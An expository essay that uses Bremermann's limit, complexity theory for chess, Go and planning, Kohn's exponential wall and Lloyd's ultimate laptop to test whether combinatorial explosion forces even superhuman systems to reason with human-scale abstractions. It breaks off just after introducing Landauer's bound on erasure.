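# Combinatorial explosion, the physical limits of computation, and why even superhuman systems would keep coarse abstractions

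## The argument and where it came from

Combinatorial explosion is the very fast growth in the number of possible states of a system as parts are added, and in the number of possible plans as steps are added. Physics limits how much a machine of a given mass can compute in a given time. Together, these facts suggest that no mind, however advanced, can track the world in full detail. The question is whether a mind far more capable than ours would still think in terms of objects and kinds, such as trees, storms and prices, or would track everything in detail.

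The answer matters to researchers who study the internals of trained AI models, hoping to learn from the concepts inside them. If a superhuman model uses summaries at scales that people recognize, researchers may be able to use its findings. Otherwise, they could describe the model correctly and still learn nothing useful.

### States, summaries and two kinds of growth

A state is a complete description of a system at one moment, at a stated level of detail. For a panel of n light switches, each either on or off, a state here gives the position of every switch and leaves out everything else, such as the wiring. The state space is the set of all the states the panel could be in. The panel has 2^n states, because each added switch doubles the number. Ten switches have 1,024 states, twenty have just over a million, and 300 have about 2 × 10^90.

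Growth like 2^n is exponential in n, and growth like n^2 or n^3 is polynomial. The number of pairs among n switches, n(n − 1)/2, grows polynomially. Ten switches form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. The number of states, 2^n, grows exponentially, reaching about 10^30 for a hundred switches.

An abstraction, or summary, is a many-to-one map that treats different detailed states as the same. One abstraction of the panel is the number of switches that are on. For ten switches, it replaces 1,024 states with eleven possible counts, and a count of five covers 252 of those states. The grain of an abstraction is how much detail it keeps. "At least one light is on" is coarser than the count because it has only two cases, while a separate count for each floor of the house is finer. All three are lossy, meaning that nobody can recover the full list of switch settings from them. A lossless description,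 such as "the first 150 on, the rest off", does allow this, but only a small minority of states have one much shorter than the list itself.

How good a summary is depends on its purpose. If the lamps in a house are alike, knowing how many are on is enough to work out the electricity bill, but not to tell whether the cellar stairs are lit.

### Bremermann's limit

The physical half of the argument goes back to Hans Bremermann, a mathematician at Berkeley. In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962), he conjectured that no data-processing system, artificial or living, can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass. He used "process" to mean sending bits over the channels inside the machine, for instance between memory and arithmetic unit, and he counted the power supply as part of the mass.

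Bremermann reasoned that a machine can act on information only if something physical carries it, and he took energy levels as the carrier. A machine that has energy E and can tell energy levels apart only to within ΔE stores the most information by dividing the energy among E/ΔE markers that carry one bit each. Einstein's relation E = mc² caps the energy of a machine of mass m. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, in the form Bremermann used, requires that ΔE × Δt be at least h, where Δt is the duration of the measurement and h is Planck's constant, so faster measurements are less exact. Together, these limits allow at most mc²/h bits per second. In centimetres, grams and seconds, c² is about 9 × 10^20 and h is about 6.6 × 10^-27, which gives about 1.4 × 10^47 bits per second for one gram, a figure Bremermann rounded up.

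He acknowledged the bound's weaknesses. When some colleagues told him it was too imprecise, he replied that it was valuable because it was universal, applying to serial and parallel machines alike, however they were built. It also leaves out the mass of the measuring apparatus and the redundancy that reliable computing requires, so a real machine would fall well short of it. Later physicists derived the speed limit more carefully, but the argument depends less on the exact number than on there being a limit. Krippendorff, a student of Ashby's, notes in his dictionary entry *Bremermann's Limit* that the bound applies only to physical events within the machine, not to the outside events that its symbols represent. For example, a few marks on paper, such as 2^1000, can stand for a number to which no machine could count.

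To show how small the limit is, Bremermann imagined a computer the size of the Earth that had run for the Earth's whole age. He put the Earth's mass at under 6 × 10^27 grams and its age at no more than 10^10 years of π × 10^7 seconds each. At 2 × 10^47 bits per gram per second, such a computer would have processed a little under 4 × 10^92 bits, and Bremermann gave the total as about 10^93. He compared this with the searches that people wanted machines to make. Chess has about 10^120 possible move sequences, a figure he took from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. A mosaic of 100 × 100 black or white cells has 2^10,000 possible patterns, roughly 10^3,000, and is a cruder picture than a 1962 television could show. Theorem proving also leads to trees of possibilities that grow exponentially. He concluded that "sheer speed" would not remove the difficulties that researchers were having with pattern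 recognition and theorem proving.

If one bit of processing is enough for each state, the Earth-sized computer could go through all the states of 308 switches, because 2^308 is about 5 × 10^92. A second Earth-sized computer would double the total processing but add only one switch (author's arithmetic).

If the conjecture holds, Bremermann had shown that no machine can go through all the patterns of a mosaic one by one. He had not shown, or claimed to show, that no machine can recognize a pattern. He was interested in how evolution gets around the same obstacle. Suppose that each of an organism's genes has two variants and that fitness depends on the combination. With 30 genes, there are about a billion combinations to compare. With 300, there are about 10^90, which he counted as out of reach. Strictly, the Earth-sized computer could still process some 500 bits for each combination (author's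 arithmetic), but that is hardly enough to work out its fitness. With 10,000 genes, the number is again around 10^3,000, yet evolution has produced working organisms.

A search can avoid trying every combination by changing one gene at a time and keeping whatever helps. Bremermann pointed out that this soon reaches what he called a point of stagnation, where no single change is an improvement but several changes made together might be. The number of ways to choose k genes out of n is largest when k is half of n, where it grows nearly as fast as 2^n, so searching for the right group of changes can bring back the combinatorial explosion. He suspected that sexual reproduction exists to get populations past such points. With a programmer, S. Salaff, he tried a "mating game" on a computer, which combined candidate solutions that had got stuck in different places. The results on systems of linear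 equations were unremarkable. On linear programming, where the task is to minimize a cost subject to linear constraints, the method came close to the solution within seconds for problems of up to four variables, but with eight variables the whole population drifted to one side and got stuck. These were small experiments with one early method, but Bremermann's own remedy was a cleverer way to search that did not use summaries.

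### From Ashby's question to Cherniak's ideal computer

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), applied the limit to the problem of control. He had long counted the states of systems, and he called this number variety. *Transcomputability, (Glanville’s corollary of) Ashby’s law of requisite variety and epistemic processes* (Fischer, 2018) illustrates the idea with British traffic lights, whose three lamps, each on or off, allow eight combinations. Traffic control uses only four of them. A system may therefore take up far fewer states than it could in principle, and this qualification applies to every large figure in this debate.

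Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a controller needs at least as many states as the thing it controls; with fewer, it must respond to some different situations in the same way. In 1964 Ashby connected this law to Bremermann's result. He extended the bound from the Earth to the universe ("Everything material stops at 10^100"), described the systems theorist as limited to that amount but facing vastly larger problems, and asked, "What is he to do?" Extending the bound from the Earth to everything material raises the limit from 308 switches to 332 (author's arithmetic).

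Under the law, a controller that cannot gain states can still treat several states of its object as one. Fischer lists this grouping among the standard means of matching controller and object, but warns that the coarsening can impoverish. Ashby's own research was on breaking complex systems into smaller interactions, an idea his student Krippendorff credits to him in *Ross Ashby's Information Theory* (2009). For the panel, this would mean recording how often each pair of switches stands in each of its four combinations, and ignoring any pattern that shows only across three or more switches. A panel of 300 switches has 44,850 pairs, which require 179,400 numbers (author's arithmetic). That total is polynomial in n and easy to store. This method is also a summary, but it merges patterns of behaviour rather than single states, so two panels with the same pair tables count as the same even if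 their larger patterns differ.

Ashby also tried to define how far a relation can be decomposed. He used the word "cylindrance" for the number of variables one must consider jointly to reconstruct a relation among them. *Bremermann's limit*, part of an index to his journal on ashby.info, summarizes a 1966 note as saying that nobody can study an arbitrary relation of cylindrance above 270. Because this limit is for arbitrary relations, a relation among a thousand variables may still be quite manageable if it breaks up into relations among three or four.

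A 1965 entry in the same index gives a much higher limit, where the impossible task is to select one item from more than 10^(10^47). The exponent presumably comes from Bremermann, since it is close to the number of bits he allowed one gram of matter in one second. The limit is so much larger than 10^100 because choosing among N items need not involve looking at each one. With yes-or-no questions that each halve the field, the choice takes about log2 N steps. Someone who wants all 300 switches off can walk along the panel and turn off whichever are on, without considering 10^90 states. The size of a state space therefore limits tasks that require going through it item by item, but it may not limit others.

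Later writers in cybernetics sometimes forgot this. Fischer reports a 1979 calculation by a writer named Robinson, in which a class of 30 pupils, each with 100 possible states, has 10^60 states between them, and a teacher would need a computer with the mass of the Earth even to begin thinking about them. On Bremermann's figures, a single tonne of matter could process 10^60 bits in about two months (author's arithmetic). Fischer makes a more basic objection, that ordinary learning and designing do not involve astronomical computation at all. He cites chess, where programs may examine millions of lines of play while human players consider a handful of moves. Human competence seems to rest largely on ignoring most of the options. Fischer's objection is fair against anyone who concludes that a task is impossible just because the number of possibilities is huge. It also supports the view that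 capable thinkers attend selectively and ignore most of the detail.

Software testers handle the problem in much the same way. Fischer calculates that exhaustively testing a system of just 194 variables, each with three possible values, would already approach Bremermann's limit. In practice, testers therefore try typical, critical or random scenarios.

In the 1980s the philosopher Christopher Cherniak applied a similar calculation to the theory of rationality. In *Minimal Rationality* (1981), he had asked how rational a creature must be to count as an agent, and complained that philosophers accepted highly idealized answers, such as that a rational agent keeps all its beliefs consistent with one another. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), he calculated how long it would take to check this consistency with a truth table, which has one line for every way of assigning true or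 false to the basic propositions, and so 2^n lines for n independent propositions. He imagined an ideal computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton, or some 2.9 × 10^23 lines a second. In 20 billion years, longer than the universe has existed, it would complete fewer than 2 × 10^41 lines, while the table for 138 independent propositions has more than 3 × 10^41.

By comparison, Cherniak roughly estimated that an adult mind holds about three million items, including 100,000 entries of general knowledge. A person using truth tables could never finish checking even a tiny fraction of their beliefs. Truth tables are the slowest method in common use, however, so the example does not show that every way of checking 138 beliefs is hopeless. More broadly, Cherniak expected any program for a whole human mind to be "quick-and-dirty", meaning fast enough to run but formally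 incorrect or incomplete. Like Bremermann's mating game, this response to the explosion need not rely on summaries.

None of these writers focused mainly on superhuman minds. Sandberg (1999) extended the argument to them in a review of the physical limits on density, speed, size, energy dissipation and communication. In his view, these limits constrain the forms intelligent beings can take, whatever their motivations, culture or technology.

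### The five premises

The full argument, assembled from these pieces and carried on to the question about superhuman minds, has five premises:

1. The number of detailed states grows exponentially with the number of parts of a system, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of steps.
2. Physical law bounds the memory, operations and energy that any system can spend on a task, and this budget grows at best polynomially with the system's size and running time.
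3. Exhaustive treatment of detailed states or plans therefore fails for all but small systems and short plans.
4. The only general remedy is to summarize, that is, to reason with abstractions that merge many detailed states.
5. The best summaries lie at human-like scales, meaning the grain of the objects, events and categories that people ordinarily reason with, such as persons, trees, storms and prices.

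Bremermann's paper contains a version of premises 1 to 3. His budget is proportional to mass and to time, which is mild polynomial growth. Ashby comes nearest to premise 4, but the history doesn't support the word "only" in that premise, since cleverer search and quick, fallible methods are rival answers to his question. Premise 5 appears in none of these sources.

Premise 5 does not follow from the other four either. Three possible summaries of the panel of 300 switches illustrate this. The first keeps the number of switches that are on, which has 301 possible values. The second keeps only the positions of the first eight switches, which have 256 possible combinations. The third reads the whole panel as a binary number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 301, which again has 301 possible values. All three reduce about 10^90 states to a few hundred, so the budget gives no reason to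 prefer one over another. A person would pick the count, and that would be the right choice for predicting the electricity bill, but the reason depends on the lamps and the bill, which premises 1 to 4 do not mention.

The same gap appears in how much detail to keep. A person with a short-term memory of about six chunks, the figure Cherniak uses, might keep six switches exactly in mind. A machine with room to list 10^20 states could follow 66 (author's arithmetic). Both fall far short of 300 and must summarize, but the machine's summary is too detailed for any person to work with. The limits on computation require abstractions to be coarser than the physics, but they don't require them to be as coarse as human thought.

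Support for premise 5 would have to come from somewhere else. The world may have regularities at the scale of trees and storms that any capable system would find worth tracking, or systems trained on human language and human tasks may pick up human categories. Both claims are disputed. Cherniak touched on the difficulty in a footnote about how compactly a brain could store its concepts. He wrote that the natural divisions of the physical and biological world fit only roughly with the concepts that matter to people, and gave "telephone" and "bachelor" as examples. If he was right, some human-like summaries are as coarse as they are because of human needs, and a system without those needs would have less reason to share them.

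## How states and plans multiply

Even under Premise 1, a single state is easy to write down. For a panel of n switches, one state takes n bits, one for each switch. The panel of 300 switches needs 300 bits, about as many as a computer uses to store 38 letters of text, and a panel twice as large needs twice as many.

Exponential growth appears when a planner tabulates every state or compares courses of action. A table that lists which switch to flip next for every setting of the panel has 2^n entries, one for each state. A full search over courses of action visits about b^d sequences, where b is the number of choices at each step (the branching factor) and d is the number of steps the planner looks ahead (the horizon). With 300 switches to choose from at each step, there are about 6 × 10^24 ways to make ten flips in a row (author's arithmetic).

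The argument therefore applies to tables and searches, not to record-keeping. A machine could store the exact state of the panel in a tiny memory and still be unable to compare every plan for the next forty steps. A record of a physical object can also be too large to keep, since a litre of water has some 3 × 10^25 molecules (author's arithmetic). But the size of a classical record grows only in proportion to the amount of water, so doubling the memory doubles the amount of water a machine can record, while the same doubling lets a table cover only one more switch.

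Searches also grow differently from tables, because different sequences of actions can lead to the same state. Flipping switch 4 and then switch 9 gives the same panel as flipping 9 and then 4, so the 6 × 10^24 sequences of ten flips lead to only about 1.4 × 10^18 different settings (author's arithmetic). The gap widens with longer sequences, because the number of sequences keeps rising while the number of states stops at 2^300. A planner can save a great deal of work by remembering which states it has already examined, but the memory this requires also grows exponentially with the size of the panel.

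### The counts for chess and Go

Board games are the usual illustration because their rules define what counts as a state and what counts as a move. Bremermann's figure of 10^120 chess games also appears in a 1950 paper by Claude Shannon, whose reasoning Yong and Yong (2019) retrace in *An estimation method for game complexity*. From a collection of master games, Shannon estimated about 10^3 options for each pair of moves, one by White and one by Black, and an average game of about 80 half-moves, or 40 pairs. Multiplying 10^3 by itself 40 times gives 10^120. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025), which compares the 960 starting positions of a chess variant, cites a branching factor of about 35 per half-move for the middle of a game. Over 80 half-moves, that gives about 3 × 10^123 sequences (author's arithmetic). Both figures are based on averages, so only their rough size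 is meaningful.

Yong and Yong also estimate such totals without listing the games. A program plays a game by choosing each move at random from the legal ones, then multiplies the numbers of options it had at each turn. Averaged over many random games, this product approaches the total number of possible games. This works because a game whose product is X comes up with probability 1/X, so each possible game contributes exactly 1 to the average. For tic-tac-toe, ten trials of 2,000 random games each gave estimates between 248,988 and 260,562. The true number is 255,168.

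Chess has far fewer positions than games, because different orders of moves often lead to the same position. In *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, John Tromp based that figure on a random sample of two million positions. He and Peter Österlund, who adapted his own chess program, determined whether each was legal by finding either a game that leads to it or a proof that none does. Tromp reported in the forum thread *On the number of chess positions* that 56,011 positions in an earlier sample of a million were legal, and he put the error in the resulting estimate at about one per cent. Another member of the thread noted that 149 bits are enough to identify any legal position. With 35 choices per half-move, there are already more sequences of 29 half-moves than legal positions (author's arithmetic).

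Ordinary play reaches only a small fraction of this state space. In *Chess, Ludemes and Trees*, Cazenave (2022) reports a proof by Daniel Gourion that fewer than 4 × 10^37 arrangements of pieces can arise without a pawn being promoted to another piece. Even if each arrangement counted as 500 positions, to allow for whose turn it is and for special moves such as castling, the total would be less than one in 10,000 of all legal positions (author's arithmetic).

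In Go, each of the 361 points is empty, black or white, which allows at most 3^361 arrangements, or about 1.7 × 10^172 (author's arithmetic). Luo (2015), in *Solving a Mathematical Problem in Square War*, quotes a figure of about 10^171 for the legal ones. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) deals with a rule that forbids any move recreating an earlier board, so two games can arrive at the same board and still differ in which moves are legal. Under this rule, a complete state includes the earlier boards, which raises the number of states far above 10^171. Recording one state still takes little space. Nine bits can name any point on the board or a pass, so the full history of a 250-move game fits into 2,250 bits (author's arithmetic).

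| Game | Bits to record one position | Possible positions | Possible games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 15 | at most 19,683 | 255,168 |
| Connect Four | 67 | at most 1.1 × 10^20 | about 8.3 × 10^28 |
| Chess | 149 | about 4.8 × 10^44 | at least 10^120 |
| Go | at most 573 | about 10^171 | over 10^240 for the first 100 moves alone |

Yong and Yong estimated the total number of Connect Four games. The author calculated the limits on positions for the two smallest games, the bits for every game but chess, and the number of Go openings.

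Bremermann's Earth-sized computer, which could process a total of about 10^93 bits, could in principle fill in a table of all chess positions, but not all Go positions. It could not list all possible games of either. Whether chess is out of reach for every possible machine therefore depends on whether the machine must work through games or only positions.

### Why a large number is not enough

Perfect play can be easy to compute even in a game with a huge number of positions. Aviezri Fraenkel, a mathematician at the Weizmann Institute, made this point in a note in Plus' *Editorial* (2006). Several writers had claimed that chess is hard because it has so many possible moves, and Fraenkel answered with the game of nim. Two players take turns removing any number of tokens from one pile, and whoever takes the last token wins. With 140 piles of up to 140 tokens each, nim has 141^140 positions,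 or about 10^301 (author's arithmetic). Yet a computer can work out the winning strategy in seconds.

The method is to write the size of each pile in binary, one below the other, and count the ones in each column. The player to move is losing exactly when every column contains an even number of ones. For example, piles of 3, 4 and 5 tokens are 011, 100 and 101 in binary, and only the middle column has an odd number of ones. Removing two tokens from the first pile is a winning move because it leaves 001, 100 and 101, with an even number of ones in every column.

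This rule is an abstraction. Piles of up to 140 tokens need eight columns, and noting whether each column's total is odd or even sorts 10^301 positions into 256 groups (author's arithmetic). The grouping loses information, but the player can always tell from it who is winning. A beginner would be unlikely to think of it, and would more naturally look at which piles are large and which are small.

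In an expanded version of the note, Fraenkel (2006) asked whether chess might also have an easy strategy that nobody has found. He thought it unlikely, mainly because of a theorem about how the difficulty of chess grows with the size of the board.

### What is proved about games

Complexity theorists study how the cost of solving a problem grows with the size of the input. By a problem they mean a whole family of cases, such as deciding who can win from a given position on a board of any size, and they usually measure the cost of the hardest case of each size. Four classes of problem matter here, where n is the size of the input:

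- P contains the problems that some algorithm can solve in a time polynomial in n.
- NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes longer.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in n, however long it takes. A machine with m bits of memory can pass through about 2^m configurations before it repeats itself, so it may run for an exponentially long time.
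- EXPTIME contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time.

Each class includes the ones above it in the list. Theorists have proved that P is smaller than EXPTIME. They have not proved that P differs from NP or even from PSPACE, though most expect that it does. A problem is hard for a class if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class, and it is complete if it also belongs to the class. An EXPTIME-complete problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, but the same conclusion for a PSPACE-complete problem depends on the unproven assumption that P ≠ PSPACE.

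Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who can win from an arbitrary chess position on an n × n board is EXPTIME-complete. This rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without any unproved assumption, but it does not cover the ordinary board. Fraenkel accepted that 8 × 8 chess might have an easy perfect strategy that somehow depends on the number 8, although he doubted it. The theorem also leaves out the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. With that rule, games have polynomial length and the problem falls within PSPACE, so any proof that it is hard would again need an unproved assumption. Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980) showed that Go on boards of any size is PSPACE-hard, but concluding from this that Go is hard requires the same assumption.

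### What is proved about planning

Planning problems are more relevant to the argument than board games. STRIPS, a formalism from the early 1970s, is a standard way to describe them. A state is a list of conditions, each true or false. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. The task is to find actions that lead from a given state to a goal. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that just deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even if no action has more than two preconditions and two postconditions. This setting favours the planner, who knows the whole state, can rely on every action to work, and may accept any plan that reaches the goal.

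An algorithm can determine whether a plan exists using only polynomial memory, by repeatedly splitting the problem in half. With n conditions there are 2^n states, and a plan never needs to visit the same state twice, so if any plan exists, there is one with fewer than 2^n steps. The algorithm tries every possible halfway state in turn and checks, by the same method, whether both halves of the plan are possible. Each round halves the maximum length, so after n rounds only single steps remain, and the algorithm has to remember only about n states of n bits each. For 300 conditions, that is some 90,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes, but trying all the halfway states can take far more than 2^300 steps (author's arithmetic). The hardness half of Bylander's proof shows that actions can imitate the steps of a computer, so a general planner would have to be able to work out what any computer with polynomial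 memory will eventually do.

Plans can also be exponentially long. Suppose a panel has a row of 300 switches, all off. A switch can be turned on only when all the switches to its left are on, and turning it on turns all of those off. There is never more than one possible action, and the panel counts upwards in binary, so getting every switch on takes 2^300 − 1 steps (author's example). Because the branching factor is 1, the difficulty comes entirely from the length of the plan. Still, anyone who notices the binary counting can tell at once that the plan exists and how long it is.

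Bylander also identified some kinds of planning that are easy, such as when every action changes a single condition and may require conditions to be true but not false. This covers a slightly modified version of the blocks world, a classic test problem in which a robot rearranges stacks of blocks. The planner can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block. But Bylander cites proofs that finding the shortest plan for the blocks world is NP-hard, so the difficulty comes from requiring the best plan rather than a good one.

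The hardness results hold for any planning method, and Bylander lists hierarchical planning among those covered. That matters for premise 4 because a hierarchical planner works with abstractions, settling an outline before the details. If P ≠ PSPACE, abstractions cannot make every planning problem tractable. They can help on some problems or produce imperfect plans, but a general method that relies on them must give up some guarantee.

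Most planners also have to act without seeing the whole state. The usual model is the Markov decision process, in which actions bring rewards and have uncertain outcomes with known probabilities. A planner who always sees the state can compute the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, in time polynomial in the number of states. But the input lists every state, and for the panel that list has 2^n entries. Describing the system more compactly does not help in general. Mundhenk, Goldsmith, Lusena and colleagues (2000), in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, treat it as proved that no algorithm can compute the optimal policy in time polynomial in the size of a very compact description.

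When a planner sees only part of the state, the possibilities it must plan for can multiply rapidly with only a few states, because the best action can depend on everything it has observed so far. With two possible observations at each step, there are about a million possible histories after 20 steps and 2 × 10^90 after 300 (author's arithmetic). Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this planning problem is PSPACE-complete, even when the horizon is no longer than the number of states. They also showed that even after unlimited computation in advance, a planner limited to polynomial time and memory at each step most likely could not carry out an optimal policy.

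Accepting a slightly worse policy does not solve this either. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several versions of the problem, polynomial-time algorithms cannot guarantee a policy within a constant factor of the best. Some of these results are proved outright, and others assume that certain complexity classes differ. Considering only small policies lowers the complexity class, according to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, but the lower class still includes all of NP. These theorems limit guarantees about value loss, which is how much worse a plan made with an abstraction does than the best possible plan. A fast method of summarizing that kept value loss small on every problem of this kind would contradict them, so such a guarantee has to rely on special features of the problem at hand.

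### Kohn's exponential wall

In quantum physics, the storage needed to describe even a single state can grow exponentially with the number of particles. The positions of 1,000 classical particles at one moment are 3,000 numbers. The wavefunction of 1,000 electrons has a value for every possible combination of their positions, so storing it can take as much space as a table with an entry for every classical arrangement.

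The physicist Walter Kohn, who shared the 1998 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in his *Nobel Lecture* (1999) that the wavefunction of more than about 1,000 electrons is in general "not a legitimate scientific concept", because nobody could calculate or record it accurately enough. He estimated that recording it would take q^(3N) bits, where N is the number of electrons and q is a small number that depends on the accuracy required. With q = 3 and N = 1,000, this is about 10^1431 bits (author's arithmetic), which Kohn gave roughly as 10^1500. By comparison, he put the number of protons and neutrons in the accessible universe at about 10^80.

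Calculation becomes impractical much sooner, at what Kohn called an exponential wall. He estimated that an accurate wavefunction for N electrons has p^(3N) adjustable parameters, with p between 3 and 10. A computer that could handle a billion parameters would manage about six electrons, and Kohn thought clever methods might raise this to about 20. A hundred electrons would need some 10^150 parameters.

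Small errors also compound. Kohn imagined 100 separate molecules of ten electrons each, and an approximate wavefunction for each molecule that has an overlap of 0.99 with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap for the whole collection is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37. For 1,000 molecules it is about 0.00005, so the combined wavefunction is almost entirely wrong even though each molecule's wavefunction is nearly right.

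Kohn warned that only the logarithms of his estimates should be taken seriously. The estimates also assume that the electrons interact throughout. His separate molecules would be easy to record, because one could store the wavefunction of a single molecule and the number of copies.

Density functional theory, which Kohn developed with Pierre Hohenberg and Lu Sham in the 1960s, uses the electron density, the average concentration of electrons at each point in space, instead of the many-electron wavefunction. The density depends on only three coordinates, regardless of the number of electrons. Storing it on a grid with 100 points along each axis therefore takes a million numbers (author's arithmetic). Hohenberg and Kohn showed that one can find a system's lowest energy by searching over densities instead of wavefunctions. Kohn and Sham then turned the problem into equations for single electrons.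 At the time of the lecture, computing time grew roughly as the square or cube of the number of atoms, and calculations could handle hundreds of atoms, compared with about ten for traditional methods.

The density does not directly show how the position of one electron affects the positions of the others, so a term for the exchange-correlation energy has to account for this. Physics Today's *A half century of density functional theory* explains that an exact expression for this term exists in principle, but nobody knows it, so practical work depends on approximations. The theory's success shows that a summary can get past an exponential wall when the question is narrow enough, in this case mostly about energies and densities. Kohn also valued the density because people can picture it even for very large systems, while a wavefunction calculation with up to a billion terms is hard to comprehend.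 Getting past the wall required only a smaller description, whether or not people could picture it.

A quantum computer could hold some of these states directly in its hardware. However, Aaronson (2004), in *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World*, disputes the common belief that it works like exponentially many ordinary computers running at once.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

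The most serious objection to relying on the hardness theorems is that they concern the worst case of each size, while the problems people need to solve may be much easier. The best-known example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any choice of values for a formula's true-or-false variables makes the formula true. Cherniak's check of whether beliefs are consistent is one such problem. Satisfiability is NP-complete, yet engineers who verify chip designs and software routinely solve formulas with far more variables than the 138 that were too many for Cherniak's ideal computer.

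They can do this because industrial formulas have structure. Most variables appear together with only a few others, and fixing one value often settles many more. A modern solver works out these consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the combination of choices that caused it and rules that combination out for the rest of the search. In planning, Bylander similarly accepted methods that efficiently solve most but not all cases, as long as partial or approximate solutions are good enough.

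An algorithm's growth rate alone does not determine whether it is practical at a given input size. For n = 300, an exponential algorithm that takes 1.01^n steps needs only about 20 steps, while a polynomial algorithm that takes n^10 steps needs about 6 × 10^24 (author's arithmetic).

The counting in premise 1 still holds, but having too many states to list does not mean that nobody can find the exact answer. Nim players and satisfiability solvers find exact answers without listing every state. Showing that a superhuman system must settle for imperfect plans therefore requires evidence about the problems it will actually face, which worst-case theorems cannot provide.

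Some of those problems will probably be hard because people make them hard. Chess players steer towards positions that their opponents cannot work out, and cryptographers design ciphers to have no exploitable structure. When a problem does have structure, using it often means treating many states as one. Nim players do this when they check whether each column is odd or even, and a satisfiability solver does it when it rejects every assignment that contains a bad combination. Easy problems may therefore still need summaries, but those summaries do not necessarily make the answer worse.

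## The physical limits on memory, speed and energy

The number of states and plans matters only relative to the computing resources a machine has to handle them. According to Premise 2, physical law limits these resources and allows them to grow only polynomially. A limit that follows from physical law is fundamental, meaning that better engineering cannot remove it.

The usual worked example is a one-kilogram, one-litre computer that Lloyd called the "ultimate laptop". In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), he calculated how fast it could run and how much it could store if the laws of physics were the only limits. He did not claim that anyone could build it.

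### Energy limits speed

A computer works by changing from one distinguishable state to another. In quantum mechanics, two states are orthogonal when some measurement can always tell them apart. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proved that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, takes at least h/(4E) to reach an orthogonal state, where h is Planck's constant. The system can therefore make at most 4E/h such changes per second.

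A quantum state is a combination of components with different energies, and each component oscillates at a frequency proportional to its energy. The state becomes orthogonal to its initial state only when the components are out of phase enough for their contributions to cancel. Margolus and Levitin showed that this takes at least πħ/(2E) for a state with average energy E. An equal superposition of states with energies 0 and 2E takes exactly this long, so the bound cannot be tighter. An older bound uses the spread of energies instead of the average. Levitin and Toffoli note in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (2009) that the two bounds agree when the spread equals the average, as it does in this superposition.

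One kilogram has an energy mc² of about 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows up to 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. That is four times Bremermann's figure before he rounded it up (author's arithmetic). Bremermann's derivation is no longer accepted, and Lloyd describes his reading of the uncertainty principle as a fallacy. A long computation runs at half the maximum rate, because passing through many different states is slower than alternating between two.

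Parallel processing does not raise the total number of operations per second, because dividing the energy among N logic gates makes each gate run N times more slowly.

Limiting a computer's energy does not by itself limit its speed, however. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, described a quantum system that carries out a circuit of G logic gates while passing through only about three orthogonal states, however large G is. The system includes a clock and is spread over a wide range of clock readings at once, like a broad wave. The circuit finishes once the wave has travelled about twice its own width, which takes roughly as long as flipping a single bit. Jordan concluded that a speed limit also requires limits on how densely matter can hold information and how fast signals can travel.

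Physics sets limits of both kinds. In the version Jordan describes, the clock also needs about one extra quantum bit per gate, so the speed gained for a given energy rises only in proportion to the hardware. His result makes the figure of 5.4 × 10^50 less certain, but it gives no reason to expect exponential growth.

### Energy and space limit memory

A system with N distinguishable states can store log2 N bits. The Bekenstein bound, which the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived by studying black holes, limits the information in a sphere of radius R and energy E to 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. A rough argument for the bound is that a particle inside the sphere must have a wavelength that fits, and shorter wavelengths mean higher energies. Each particle therefore has an energy of at least about ħc/R, so the sphere can hold at most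 about RE/(ħc) particles. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, with a radius of 6.2 centimetres, the bound is 1.6 × 10^42 bits (author's arithmetic).

Lloyd's estimate for his laptop is about 75 billion times lower. He imagined that all its matter had turned into radiation and used the number of distinguishable states that radiation could have to calculate a capacity of 2.13 × 10^31 bits, at a temperature of nearly 600 million degrees. The two figures differ because the Bekenstein bound covers every possible system, including black holes, which reach it, while Lloyd's estimate covers hot radiation filling one litre. Undiscovered kinds of particle would make little difference to his estimate, since even ten thousand times as many kinds would raise it only tenfold.

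Lloyd also considered other arrangements of the same kilogram:

| One kilogram arranged as | Bits of memory | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation filling one litre | 2.1 × 10^31 | 5.4 × 10^50 |
| Ordinary matter, one bit per atomic nucleus | about 10^25 | about 10^40 |
| A black hole | 3.8 × 10^16 | 5.4 × 10^50 |

The black hole would be far smaller than a proton and would hold about five petabytes, which a few hundred large hard drives can already store (author's arithmetic). Its advantage is that signals travel almost no distance. In the litre of radiation, each bit can flip some ten billion times while light crosses the machine, so distant parts must work mostly independently. In the black hole, every bit can affect every other in about the time one flip takes. It is unclear whether anyone could program one, and Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole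 quantum computers*, concluded that correcting errors would be intractable even in a very small black hole.

The row for ordinary matter is the most relevant to machines someone might build. Even these machines would be limited by how fast they can move data. Reading and writing 10^23 bits one after another, at 10^12 bits per second, would take thousands of years.

### Erasing information costs energy

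Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.87 × 10^-21 joules.

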